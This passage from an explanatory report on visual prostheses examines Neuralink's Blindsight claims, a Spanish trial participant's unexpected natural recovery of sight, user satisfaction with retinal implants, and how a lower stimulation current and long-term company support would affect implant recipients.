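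That same month, Musk expected the first human implants within 6 to 12 months. On November 1, 2026, *Elon Musk says Neuralink is ready to cure blindness* (Tom's Hardware) reported his claim that Blindsight was only waiting for regulators. On December 4, Delgado (2026), in *Neuralink se acerca a uno de los mayores sueños de Elon Musk*, still wrote that the first implantation would come "soon". The FDA cleared a large Neuralink trial in November, but it was for people with ALS, a disease that causes progressive paralysis (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*).

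In September, a made-up story spread online that Neuralink had restored the sight of a blind cat called Kaya. AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight* traced it to websites that imitate real news outlets. No human results support Musk's claim that Blindsight will work for people who have never seen, and the claim goes beyond what the Chicago team is prepared to test.

### A participant who regained natural sight

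One man in the Spanish trial regained some ordinary vision, which the implant was not meant to restore. Alfaro, Soo and colleagues (2026) describe his case in *The unexpected sight*. He was 65 and had lost his sight when the blood supply to his optic nerves failed, first in one eye and six weeks later in the other. He had been blind for almost four years when surgeons implanted a 100-electrode Utah array.

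Two days after the operation, while the team was testing individual electrodes, the man said he could see lights and movement in front of him. The researchers initially suspected spontaneous phosphenes, which often increase after such surgery. But when a researcher held their arms in different positions, he described every position correctly. Within a month he reached the top score on tests of light, location and movement, and he later read large letters and words. These formal tests took place with the array switched off, so he was seeing through his eyes.

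According to Alfaro and colleagues, his acuity with both eyes was 23 times the starting level after six months, and still 11 times that level 18 months after surgeons removed the array. These multiples are uncertain because he did not take the acuity test before surgery, when he could not see the screen. At his best, he was still blind by the World Health Organization's definition, but he could move around with more confidence and said he had become more independent.

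Electrical recordings from his scalp partly support the account. Before surgery, his brain's response to a changing checkerboard was almost undetectable. During the trial, the response through the left eye grew stronger, though it arrived late. The response through the right eye stayed weak, even though he scored better on the acuity test with that eye too.

Spontaneous improvement is fairly common in this disease, but it usually comes in the first weeks and rarely after two or three months. Alfaro and colleagues suggest that stimulation may have released substances that support neurons, or strengthened connections that had been too weak to use. They also think the man's motivation and daily visual practice contributed. Unlike the trial's other three participants, he had a left pupil that still reacted very slightly to light, so some fibres in that optic nerve had probably survived.

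The change took only two days, which leaves little time for new connections to grow, so it is more likely that weak existing ones became usable. The cause is unclear because surgery, stimulation and close attention to anything he might see all began within the same few days. Some of his vision faded after the array was removed, but the intensive practice ended then too.

The man's natural recovery makes it harder to judge whether a cortical prosthesis works. If researchers had only compared his performance before and after surgery, they could have credited the device with sight that came through his eyes. They can avoid this by testing people with the device on and off, and with their eyes covered. A company would have little evidence for promising natural recovery as a side benefit, because three of the four participants did not recover.

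Who should receive an implant may depend partly on whether any optic nerve fibres survive. A person with a few surviving fibres may have some chance of natural recovery, but an array could damage the cortex needed for it. Such damage occurred in the monkeys with 1,024 electrodes. Someone whose optic nerves have been completely destroyed has less to lose from this damage.

If stimulation caused the man's recovery, researchers do not know how much current it took. The first tests used trains of pulses at different strengths through a few electrodes, so a small amount of current may have been enough. A lower current could weaken such an effect or leave it unchanged.

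### What users value in artificial sight

People who have lived with a visual implant tend to judge it by whether it makes everyday tasks easier. About 400 people received Argus II, a retinal implant with 60 electrodes, and it helped some of them locate objects and find their way. But in one long-term study, all ten participants had stopped using it, after about three years on average. They were only modestly satisfied, mainly because it performed poorly, gave a poor image and took a lot of mental effort.

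PRIMA's users have been more positive. After a year, 22 of the 32 people tested reported medium to high satisfaction, and most used the device to read, which AMD had made difficult or impossible. The Spanish man instead valued his recovered sight for making him more confident in moving around and more independent in daily tasks. He had already learned to use accessible technology but did not read Braille.

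These reports suggest that a small gain can be worthwhile if it helps with something the person cares about, and that people may stop using a device even if it restores some sight. The reports come from people who chose an implant or joined a trial, so they may not reflect what blind people in general want. Someone who already gets around well with a cane or guide dog and reads with a screen reader may see little reason to have brain surgery for a few spots of light.

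The amount of current does not appear among the reasons for giving up Argus II. A user cannot feel whether an electrode delivers 40 or 60 µA, but would notice if better control of the current made phosphenes steadier or easier to interpret. Reducing the mental effort of using a device might therefore matter more to users than reducing the current itself.

### What a lower current could change for these candidates

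A smaller current would not make many more people eligible, because eligibility depends on where the damage is and whether the person once had normal sight. A person with glaucoma and a healthy visual cortex could be a candidate at today's currents, whereas a stroke that destroys the visual cortex rules a person out at any current.

If researchers showed that a new stimulation method caused fewer seizures, they might eventually consider implants for some of the people whom the Chicago team would now exclude because of past seizures.

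For people who are already eligible, a lower current would matter most at home, where no team is watching for after-discharges. A larger margin between the normal operating current and the current that starts a seizure would make unsupervised use easier to justify. This is a practical concern because the Chicago team plans to move its device into daily life.

The surgery would stay the same. The Chicago operation takes about four hours, and recipients accept the risks of opening the skull and piercing the cortex before anyone knows how many electrodes will produce phosphenes. Software can improve how the implant works only after they have taken those risks.

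A lower current alone would not make the vision from a cortical implant less crude. PRIMA, a retinal implant, sends its signals through the inner retina, which still does some of its normal processing, and its users can read. A cortical implant bypasses that processing and must stimulate the cortex directly. People with destroyed optic nerves cannot use PRIMA, so even crude perception may be worth more to them.

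Long-term support may be the hardest of these problems to solve with better stimulation. The maker of Argus II stopped producing it in 2019 for financial reasons, which left users uncertain about repairs and treatment for late complications. Companies withdrew two other retinal implants, IRIS II in 2018 and Alpha AMS in 2019. Shah, Pathuri and colleagues list funding or economic reasons for both, and describe IRIS II implants that began to fail within 9 to 12 months.

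A prosthesis that relies on a deep-learning model could make its users more dependent on the company's support, because the model would need new data as the brain's responses drift. If the company closed or stopped updating the software, the implant might keep running on an old model that matched the user's cortex less and less well, and it might again need more current to produce the same phosphenes. To keep the benefit of a lower current for years, a recipient would need either a device that can safely recalibrate itself or an organisation that will still exist to recalibrate it.
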